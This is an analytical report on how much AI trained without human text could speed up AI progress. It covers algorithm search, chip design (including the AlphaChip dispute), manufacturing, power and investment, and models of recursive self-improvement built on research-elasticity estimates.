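| Gain | What proposed the improvement | Efficiency grows 2.25 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matrix multiplication 15% faster (invented case) | Search without human text | 50 days | 37 days | 17 days |
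| 0.7% of Google's computing power recovered | Language models | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Gemini's training time cut by 1% | Language models | 5 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| Klarna's model trained twice as fast | Language models | 312 days | 230 days | 110 days |

If a leading AI company could repeat Klarna's result on its main model, the gain would equal more than seven months of progress at the threefold rate. That seems unlikely, because experts at Google had already put a lot of work into Gemini's code, while Klarna, a payments company, probably had more waste to remove. All these figures also come from Google, which has a product to sell.

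*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), the latest work from the same line of research, applies teams of AI agents to quantum algorithms rather than AI training. The agents improved algorithms for modelling fusion, chemistry and enzymes. Supporters of a human-model-free phase want these scientific applications, but the agents were not a human-model-free system.

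AlphaEvolve's ideas come from Gemini models, which learned from human writing. AlphaEvolve also uses these models' knowledge of people. A user describes the problem in ordinary language, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that this helps the model understand what the user intends. Understanding a user's intent is a clear case of human modeling. The same study found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, so some of the credit belongs to them.

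Open alternatives rely on language models too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that uses models anyone can download and matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Developers who gave up human models would keep the evaluator and the rule for selecting programs, but they would need a replacement for the language model that writes the candidate programs.

So AlphaEvolve's gains can't simply be credited to a human-model-free phase. They do show that faster schedules and kernels were possible, and a different kind of search might have found some of them.

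AI companies' figures for how much of their code AI writes have the same problem, because language models write that code. The figures also don't measure how much faster the work gets done. If coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, AI writes all of the code but the project finishes only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. The remaining time is spent choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results.

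### How much could a system do without human text?

A system trained without human text could probably do some of the kernel work. AlphaTensor learned to combine the blocks of a large matrix multiplication on a particular chip using only measured running times. This is close to what AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, so a system without human text might well have found much of the 1% saving in Gemini's training time. It could probably also find AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduling rule, since the rule is simple and a computer can score it.

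Longer programs are much harder for such systems to write. AlphaDev is the clearest case of a system learning to program from execution alone, and its programs are tiny. Its routine for sorting up to five numbers has 63 instructions (the human benchmark has 115). The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, and one wrong instruction can ruin a program. Mankowitz and colleagues searched every program shorter than 17 instructions for sorting three numbers, about 10^32 possibilities. The search took more than three days even with shortcuts, and they considered the same search infeasible for four numbers.

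The software that trains a large AI model is much longer than a sorting routine. Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged in 2023 that their approach had limits as algorithms grew, and said they were exploring working directly in languages such as C++. AlphaEvolve, which can change entire codebases, uses language models to work in such languages. These models have learned what useful programs tend to look like, so the search can skip nearly all of the programs that a search from scratch would have to consider.

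A human-written program can provide some of this advantage by itself. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a simpler search that makes random changes and usually keeps the better results. The simpler search failed to find the best sorting programs from scratch. When the researchers gave it a good existing program to start from, it matched AlphaDev on sequences of fixed length while using less computation, but it still got stuck on programs whose steps had to vary with the input.

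In a human-model-free phase, developers could similarly let a search system improve their existing training code. That code contains some information about its programmers, but far less than the internet does. The system might find many small savings even if it couldn't write the code from scratch.

Finding another idea as valuable as the transformer would take far more computation, because testing a new neural network design means training a network, while a sorting program can be tested in a fraction of a second. In the worst case, AlphaDev considered 12 million programs. If each candidate needed a training run of 10^16 operations, a search of that size would use 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Runs that small would also hide most of an idea's benefit if a decade of progress is worth a factor of only 20 at that scale but thousands at the frontier. Runs 10,000 times larger would be more informative,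 but they would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^27 operations.

A search could avoid much of this compute by predicting most results instead of measuring them. AlphaDev learned to predict how long its programs would take to run, and the researchers had to measure fewer than 0.002% of them (fewer than 240 out of 12 million). A system that could predict the results of training runs equally well would need far less compute to search for new designs. This would be difficult because it would have to predict the results of large runs from evidence gathered mostly in small ones.

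Somebody would also have to score each design on its intended task, which for a language model means training it on human text. The search system would need only the score, so in principle it could improve language models without learning much about people. A human-model-free system might therefore still be useful for building general AI.

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev were modest projects that each took days of training on a single narrow problem. Hubinger's STEM AI would be far more capable, and might understand why a network learns well instead of testing millions of variations. The gains measured so far are therefore closer to a minimum for what it could do than to a forecast.

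### From mathematics to general ability

A human-model-free phase could also help general AI indirectly, if training on mathematics and code makes systems better at other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tests whether this happens in more than 20 reasoning models that have publicly available weights and score well on recent mathematics benchmarks. The researchers gave the models other reasoning tasks, such as science questions, coding, planning and logical deduction, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. They then calculated a Transferability Index, which measures how far a model's gains in one domain carry over to another.

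All the models did well at mathematics, but the gains carried over to other domains in only some of them. Practice at mathematics therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better in general.

The study also can't show what would happen in a system without human text, because every model in it is a language model. Where training on mathematics improved a model's conversation, it may have taught the model to reason more carefully or drawn out an ability the model had already picked up from people's writing. A STEM AI would have no such ability to draw out, so it could become very good at algebra and still be unable to hold a conversation.

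The systems that started without human text have transferred what they learned only between closely related problems, and nothing in their results resembles an improvement in general ability. Fawzi and colleagues got better results by training one AlphaTensor on many sizes of matrix than by training a separate one for each size. Training it in arithmetic modulo 2 as well changed which algorithms it found in ordinary arithmetic, though these needed no fewer multiplications. Mankowitz and colleagues had to train AlphaDev again for each new kind of program.

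Methods apply to a much wider range of problems than the trained systems do. Both AlphaTensor and AlphaDev adapted the learning method of AlphaZero, which DeepMind had built to play Go, chess and shogi. Both also used transformers, and Mankowitz and colleagues say they tried one on assembly code because transformers had succeeded in language models. In those cases, research on games and language helped technical AI, but research on technical AI can also help work on games and language.

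Researchers often use mathematics to develop training methods because answers are clearly right or wrong, and these methods have become increasingly sophisticated. A ban on human models would still allow this work and might well increase it, since more of the best researchers would be working on mathematics. Once the ban ended, a company could immediately try the same methods on a language model. Some would fail to carry over, as they did for some of the models in the 2025 study, but the company would need only a few that worked.

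## How far can they speed up chips, power and investment?

A new AI chip has to be manufactured and installed in a building with enough electricity before it can train anything. Technical AI can help at most stages of this process. The times below are rough, and the stages overlap because companies usually start on the building long before the chip is ready. The design figure is for the most advanced chips and comes from an investor's announcement, Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*.

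| Stage | What technical AI can do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: deciding what parts the chip has | Simulate and compare options | 18–36 months for architecture, layout and verification together |
| Layout: arranging the parts and wiring them up | Place components, shrink small circuits | Part of the 18–36 months |
| Verification: checking that the design behaves as intended | Write tests, find bugs | Part of the 18–36 months, and often the longest part |
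| Fabrication: printing the chip on silicon wafers | Calculate masks, spot defects | 3–5 months a batch, or 3–5 years for a new factory |
| Packaging: joining the processor to its memory | Model heat, inspect joints | Weeks to months |
| Construction of the data centre | Plan and schedule the work | 1–3 years |
| Power | Forecast demand, save electricity, speed up grid studies | About a year to well over five |

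Suppose a chip takes 30 months to get from first design to a running data centre, and design takes 12 of those months. If AI halves the design time, the cycle falls to 24 months, a fifth shorter. Even if AI makes design instantaneous, the cycle still takes 18 months.

Shortening the chip design cycle by one-fifth would raise the yearly growth in computing power per dollar from 1.3-fold to about 1.39-fold, if new designs alone produced that growth and each still brought the same improvement. After five years, a dollar would buy 5.2 times as much computing power as at the start, instead of 3.7 times. The real gain would be smaller because much of the improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, which don't arrive sooner when a design is ready earlier.

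### AlphaChip

The best-known attempt to speed up chip layout is Google's AlphaChip. Engineers have to decide where to place a chip's large blocks, called macros, which are mostly memory, and its huge numbers of tiny logic gates, called standard cells. Long wires slow signals down and waste power, but tightly packed components leave no room for the wires.

AlphaChip treats the problem as a game in which a neural network places one macro at a time, starting with an empty grid. An older method, which models wires as springs, then positions the standard cells in clusters. A program scores the finished layout on the length of its wires and how crowded its components and wires are. This score, called the proxy cost, stands in for the chip's final speed, power use and area, and AlphaChip learns to reduce it. The network can train on blocks from earlier chips before it works on a new one, a step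 Google calls pre-training.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) claimed in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that their method, later named AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that took human engineers months. They reported results for five blocks of the TPU, Google's AI chip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google has used AlphaChip in every TPU generation since 2020, to lay out more of the chip each time, and the chip company MediaTek has adapted it for its own products.

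### The dispute over AlphaChip

Some of the first doubts came from inside Google. A second team there compared the method with simulated annealing and concluded that annealing did better. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the team's paper and in 2022 fired an engineer who had tried to publish it. He sued the company, alleging fraud in the original research.

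The main outside test came from the University of California, San Diego. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, describes their 2023 attempt to reproduce Google's method on public chip designs. Google had released only part of the code, so they had to reconstruct the rest. Annealing and a commercial chip-design tool from Cadence both beat Google's method. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* gives run times based on this work of about 32 hours for Google's method, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for Cadence's tool.

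Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, collected the criticisms in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He objected that Google had published results for only five of its own blocks, using noisy measures, and had kept the designs secret. The six-hour figure excluded the time spent pre-training on 20 other blocks. Google's paper claimed better timing, although the proxy cost included no analysis of signal timing. Markov also thought that placing macros one by one on a coarse grid was a weak method, because AlphaChip can't go back and swap two macros as annealing can.

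*Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper, attached a warning to it in September 2023. A year later, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Markov said the addendum answered none of the major concerns.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run their method as described. The team had skipped pre-training, they said, which was like judging a Go program that had never seen the game. It had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, used 8 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) instead of 16, and stopped some runs before the network finished learning. The test designs were for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing, while Google's chips were made below 7 nanometres.

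They also reported a 2020 blind comparison in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. They could not publish the details because of software licences. By their count, Google had used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the later Trillium.

Goldie and colleagues denied any fraud. They quoted a record in which the fired engineer said he had suspicions but no evidence, and noted that *Nature*'s investigation had found in their favour. They added that Markov had not disclosed that he had co-written the unpublished Google paper he was reviewing or that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

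The San Diego team then repeated its tests with most of these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised by late 2025) starts from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, uses 256 collection processes, doubles the recommended amount of training and adds designs for a 7-nanometre process. The results for one large design, a four-core processor called BlackParrot in a 45-nanometre process, illustrate the findings.

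| Method | Run time | Computing used (CPU-hours) | Total wire length | Total timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64 hours | 21,507 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 11 hours | 896 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| Cadence's tool | 20 minutes | 2.6 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| Human experts | Under 12 hours | – | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

The timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive, so lower is better. AlphaChip beat annealing on this measure in six of nine tests, while annealing produced shorter wires in seven. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six tests on the larger designs. The proxy cost also predicted timing poorly. Across 30 layouts, its rank correlation with the total shortfall was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

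This makes it hard to believe that AlphaChip is generally better than the alternatives. It may still do well on TPUs, since Google can pre-train it on closely related blocks that outsiders have never seen. Google also has little reason to put bad layouts in its own chips, but its use of them mostly shows that they beat what its engineers would otherwise have produced. AlphaChip would speed up AI hardware by much only if it beat a commercial tool that anyone can license and that finishes in 20 minutes, and the public evidence suggests that it doesn't.

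### Smaller circuits

Nvidia's PrefixRL, a less disputed example, designs circuits for simple arithmetic such as addition. A simple adder, like a person adding on paper, has to wait for the carry from one column before it can finish the next. Faster adders work out many carries at once but need more circuitry. A diagram called a prefix graph records which partial results the adder combines and in what order. A 32-bit adder has up to about 2^465 possible graphs, far too many to check.

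The PrefixRL system starts with a simple graph and adds or removes one connection point at a time. Ordinary design software turns each graph into a circuit and measures its area and delay, and the system is rewarded for improving both. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) reports 32-bit adders up to 16% smaller than the best earlier designs at the same speed, and 64-bit adders up to 30% smaller. The researchers did not optimise power use because simulating it took too much computation. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool, and that the company's Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

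These circuits are used in a leading AI chip, but they are tiny. The 64-bit adder that NVIDIA pictures covers 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 circuits were that size, they would cover about 0.4 square millimetres of a chip of roughly 814 square millimetres, or 0.05%. Making them a quarter smaller would save less than 0.02% of the chip's area. Faster adders could help more than smaller ones if they let the whole chip run faster, but NVIDIA gives no figure for that.

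Another Nvidia system, NVCell, may save more time. When Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. NVCell proposes layouts, then learns by trial and error to fix places where they break the factory's rules. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that this work used to take eight engineers about ten months and now takes one GPU a night, citing a March 2026 talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. This shortens the chip's schedule only if other work had to wait for the cells.

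AlphaChip, PrefixRL and NVCell learned from circuits and measurements, without human text. Developers could keep using them throughout a human-model-free phase, and the resulting chips would run general AI just as well as scientific AI.

### Design agents and new companies

The newer tools are language-model agents, which a strict phase would rule out. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word description of a processor, and in 12 hours it produced a layout ready for manufacture without human help. The processor runs at 1.48 GHz in simulation and is about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. It measures only 70 micrometres on each side, and nobody had manufactured it.

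*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the first version of the system reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. Some people in the industry suspected that the underlying language models had been trained on public designs for similar processors. The second version designed a chip for running AI models in 80 hours.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the circuits, but a person still set the goals, suggested the main architectural ideas and decided when to stop. The agents tried their designs on reprogrammable chips, so they could measure real performance without waiting for a factory to make them. Cadence and Siemens both announced commercial agents for design and verification in February 2026, according to the references in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). Agents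 could probably save the most time in verification, which Dally says takes longer than any other stage. He also says designing a whole GPU from a prompt remains a distant goal.

OpenAI makes the most striking claim of a faster schedule, for its first chip, Jalapeño. It says that it and the chip company Broadcom took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time at one and a half to two years, but notes that Broadcom reuses a lot of circuitry from earlier customers' chips and that AI's share of the saving is unclear. The nine months may also leave out early work, because McKay reported in *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* in October 2025 that the companies had already spent 18 months on chip designs.

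AlphaChip's lead creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. The company said it would use AI to design the chips that run the next AI, and announced $300 million of new funding at a $4 billion valuation (Ricursive Intelligence, 2026). According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), the company optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks, and Goldie described what would become possible if designing a chip took a week.

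Ricursive has raised its funding, but the one-week chip is still a hope. CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* reported in January 2026 that the company had no chip on the market and no public benchmarks. Another start-up, Architect Labs, says its AI-designed chip beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano (R&D World, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). The Jetson is a small module for robots and cameras, so even if the claim holds up, it is little evidence that AI can improve the chips that train large models.

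### Manufacture and materials

Chip factories print circuits by projecting light from a patterned mask onto silicon. The features are so small that the light blurs them, so engineers distort the mask until the blurred image comes out right. Calculating the distortions is called computational lithography, and it can take a large computer cluster days or weeks. In 2023 Nvidia released cuLitho, which moves the calculation to GPUs, and said it ran up to 40 times as fast. A year later Nvidia said that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, was putting cuLitho into production, and that adding generative AI had doubled its speed.

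Computational lithography is now used in chip production, though most of the gain came from faster chips, and AI contributed the final doubling. It also speeds up only mask preparation. A factory that gets its masks two weeks earlier still needs months to take each wafer through hundreds of steps.

Nvidia reports similar gains in simulation. One partner said new software for simulating circuits and the chemistry of materials had made electromagnetic simulations up to 10 times faster (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This software isn't AI either, but systems like PrefixRL spend much of their time waiting for design software to measure a circuit (about 35 seconds for each 64-bit adder), so faster simulation could let them test many more designs.

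New materials could matter more in the long run, for instance by carrying heat out of a chip. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which looked stable enough to be worth making. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

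The same year, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought its automated analysis had misidentified many samples, often mistaking known compounds for new ones. Such errors are a serious problem for a laboratory meant to learn from its own results.

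Investors have kept funding automated laboratories. Periodic Labs, whose founders include a leader of the GNoME work, raised $300 million in 2025 to combine AI with robotic experiments. But even a very good discovery would take a long time to reach a chip factory, because chipmakers usually spend years checking that a new material forms uniform layers a few atoms thick, survives high temperatures and doesn't contaminate the factory's equipment.

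### Factories, memory and electricity

So far, AI has most clearly helped with power by reducing how much data centres use. In 2016 DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. If cooling takes 10% of the power at a 100-megawatt site, a 40% cut frees 4 megawatts for computing. DeepMind has also trained a system to control the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to the grid yet.

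In 2025 Google and PJM, which runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, announced a project to process requests for grid connections faster with AI. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied to connect about five years earlier. AI could shorten the studies and the paperwork, but somebody still has to make the transformers and build the power lines. This isn't evidence that AI has eased the shortage of power, and AI data centres are a large and growing source of demand.

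Memory is another limit. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities, and by the end of 2025 SK Hynix and Micron had found buyers for all they expected to make in 2026. A new processor design doesn't increase the memory supply, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

OpenAI's plans show how long the stages after design can take. After tape-out, Jalapeño still had to be tested, according to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. OpenAI (2025) said that Broadcom would start installing the new chips in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029, when they would draw 10 gigawatts. Installation could therefore take more than three years, about four times as long as the nine-month design. If memory or grid connections hold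 up installation, designing chips even faster would not bring the 2029 date forward.

Better designs would still help, because they can get more out of a fixed supply. If OpenAI has 10 gigawatts and a new chip does 20% more work per watt, the gain equals another 2 gigawatts at the old efficiency. Goldie makes this argument for Ricursive. She expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and she would rather make chips more efficient than build 10,000 times as many data centres. Her forecast implies that demand will multiply by about 6.3 each year, and she has an obvious interest in it. But she is right about efficiency, because when wafers and power are scarce, a more efficient chip can be worth more than one that arrives a few months earlier.

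A much more capable technical AI might also speed up construction. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how long specific technologies would take to build with very capable AI. The one public example it found is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system and calculated that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its solar capacity in weeks. Robots that assemble solar panels need little understanding of people, so a human-model-free phase could allow them. Today's limits on power are therefore good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about a phase lasting decades.

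### Who pays for the computers?

Technical AI could also speed up hardware by attracting investment. Scientific companies mostly rent or buy the same GPUs as everyone else, so their spending helps to pay for new factories and data centres. When they no longer need the GPUs, others can use them to train general models. Ricursive says it will spend part of its new funding on computing, and Nvidia is one of its investors.

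Investment is small so far. Ricursive has raised $335 million in total, less than the $600–650 million that Sequoia Capital gives as the average cost of designing a single 3-nanometre chip. Technical systems can also be cheap to train. NVIDIA used a little over 32,000 GPU-hours to train PrefixRL on 64-bit adders. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $64,000, plus the cost of the ordinary processors that ran the design software.

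AI could attract more money by making chips cheaper to design. Sequoia Capital says that 50–70% of the design cost is human labour. Halving the labour cost of a chip that costs $600 million to design would save $150–210 million, and more companies could then afford chips of their own. Some of these chips would be for general AI, but others would be for phones or medical equipment and would compete with AI chips for factory space.

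Most of the money now comes from general AI. OpenAI says that better products bring in more customers and revenue, which it reinvests in infrastructure. Its products are mainly language models, so a human-model-free phase would reduce that revenue if it kept companies from selling more powerful versions. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI pays for 90% of new AI data centres and scientific AI for 10%. If a phase cut general AI's spending by a third, scientific AI would have to spend four times as much to make up the difference. Unless cures and materials quickly became that profitable, the phase would slow the growth of computing power even while technical AI was improving the chips.

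## Could the speed-up feed on itself?

A faster algorithm is a one-off gain if it doesn't improve the system that found it. AlphaDev's sorting programs, for example, did not make AlphaDev better at programming. A feedback loop exists when an improved AI helps build the next AI, which then helps even more with the one after it.

A feedback loop can fade instead of accelerating. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster, which leads to a second improvement of 5%, then a third of 2.5%, and so on. The improvements add up to only about 20%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes such loops with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. AI can progress rapidly with a number below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration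 is visible. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop sustains itself.

### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. The delays and limits below are rough.

| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before the gain helps the next AI | Physical limit |
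|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and code | Days for a faster routine, months for a new model | The least computation a task requires |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Months to years | The energy and space each operation needs |
| Chip production | The number of factories, power plants and robots | Years | Materials, land and energy |

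*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately. Chips improve more slowly, since a 30-month cycle repeats only four times in ten years. Production is slower still, but it has a lot of room to grow, because the Earth receives energy from sunlight several thousand times faster than people use energy. Nobody knows how far software is from its limit.

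The loops can also reinforce each other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loops' combined strength is what matters. A software loop that would fade on its own could accelerate if better AI also earned enough money to buy more computers.

### When the software loop accelerates

Researchers usually describe the software loop with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. A high r means good ideas are still fairly easy to find.

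In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.25, the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.25), or about 1.74, times as much research as the last one. With twice as many researchers, it takes 1.74/2, or about 0.87, times as long. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and therefore 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

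These small differences add up. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about three years at r = 1.25, five years at r = 1 and twelve years at r = 0.8. Taken literally, the model with r = 1.25 reaches infinite efficiency in under four years, which is impossible. The model can describe a limited number of doublings at most, because r must eventually fall as software approaches its limit.

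An r below 1 isn't necessarily reassuring either. Suppose efficiency used to double once a year and full automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast. Even at r = 0.8, efficiency would then double 13 times in about four and a half years, an 8,000-fold gain, compared with four or five doublings at the old pace. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but only after those 13 would a doubling again take nearly a year.

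### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so estimates of r come from human research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07 (the ratio of the logarithms). His main interest is the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, because that determines how many AI researchers developers can afford. He also compares his result with earlier ones, including those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

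| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 times as long |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |

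Forethought's earlier report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Tadepalli lists the report's range for r as 1 to 4. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months.

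The ranges matter more than the central values because all but one include both acceleration and slowdown. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 combines four measures of efficiency growth that differ by more than a factor of ten. The fastest is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and would give an r of about 1.36 if used alone. The slowest counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, and would give about 0.1.

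### Would automated researchers run out of computers?

Software research also needs computers to test ideas on, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for GPUs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

How much a shortage of computing power would limit the speed-up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between labour and computing power is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, research speed has a ceiling. Epoch AI, in a passage the Forethought note quotes, cites a 2014 study that estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If the elasticity in research were also 0.7,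 and labour and computing power counted equally, unlimited AI researchers could make research only about five times faster.

The manufacturing figure probably does not carry over to a change this large. If today's AI researchers had only hand calculators, the same formula would imply that unlimited GPUs could speed up their work only about five times, which is absurd. But this shows only that a constant 0.7 is wrong over enormous ranges. The speed-up could still have a ceiling at 50 or 500 times.

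Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how much more computing per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase suggests that computing can easily replace labour. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for a software explosion to be possible.

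Their second model counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grow, each such experiment takes more computing power. The elasticity in this model was about zero, which means extra researchers would be almost useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, even with a constant human workforce. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

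The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some wages and most research computing. They assumed that companies always use a third as much computing for research as for training. If the true ratio is different but constant, the error would do little harm, but if the ratio changed over time, it could badly distort the second result. The first result depends on how they calculated computing prices. When they used a different method, the elasticity fell below 1, from 2.58 to 0.89.

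Ho and Whitfill considered a case between these two, with an elasticity of exactly 1. They gave computing about two-thirds of the weight in research. Doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware would then multiply research output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. This cuts the effective r to about a third of its value, so even their highest central estimate, 1.89, would become 0.63.

One reply is that better researchers could learn more from small experiments. If they could predict the results of a full-sized run from one a thousandth as large, the same chips would support a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed gain would only postpone the shortage. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Whitfill has also suggested in an online comment that the elasticity might fall over time, so that rapid progress would start but not last.

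Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they help, as the transformer largely did. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may be partly because researchers expected computing power to grow, so they looked for algorithms that would use it. If they had a fixed supply of computing power, they might find algorithms that worked well in small runs.

Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can last three months or more. In the earlier example with r = 1.25, the sixth doubling of efficiency would take only three months, which is barely enough time to train one new model. Developers could keep improving an existing model instead, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

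### Where the loop stood in 2026

Most estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's loop, which still includes human researchers, could already accelerate without more people or computers. They multiplied the gain in software efficiency from more research, the gain in AI capability from better software, and the gain in research from more capable AI. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

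They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimated a value of 1 for how efficiency responds to research effort, meaning that it grows in proportion, and about 6.5 for how capability responds to efficiency. For progress to accelerate, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

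Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said a later model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if AI gave them no help in early 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, so the true gain per point may be even lower.

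But the 9% is an average, and the later points may have been worth more. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. Two of them, who work at the AI testing organisation METR, say in a note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). They consider the most uncertain part of the calculation to be the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

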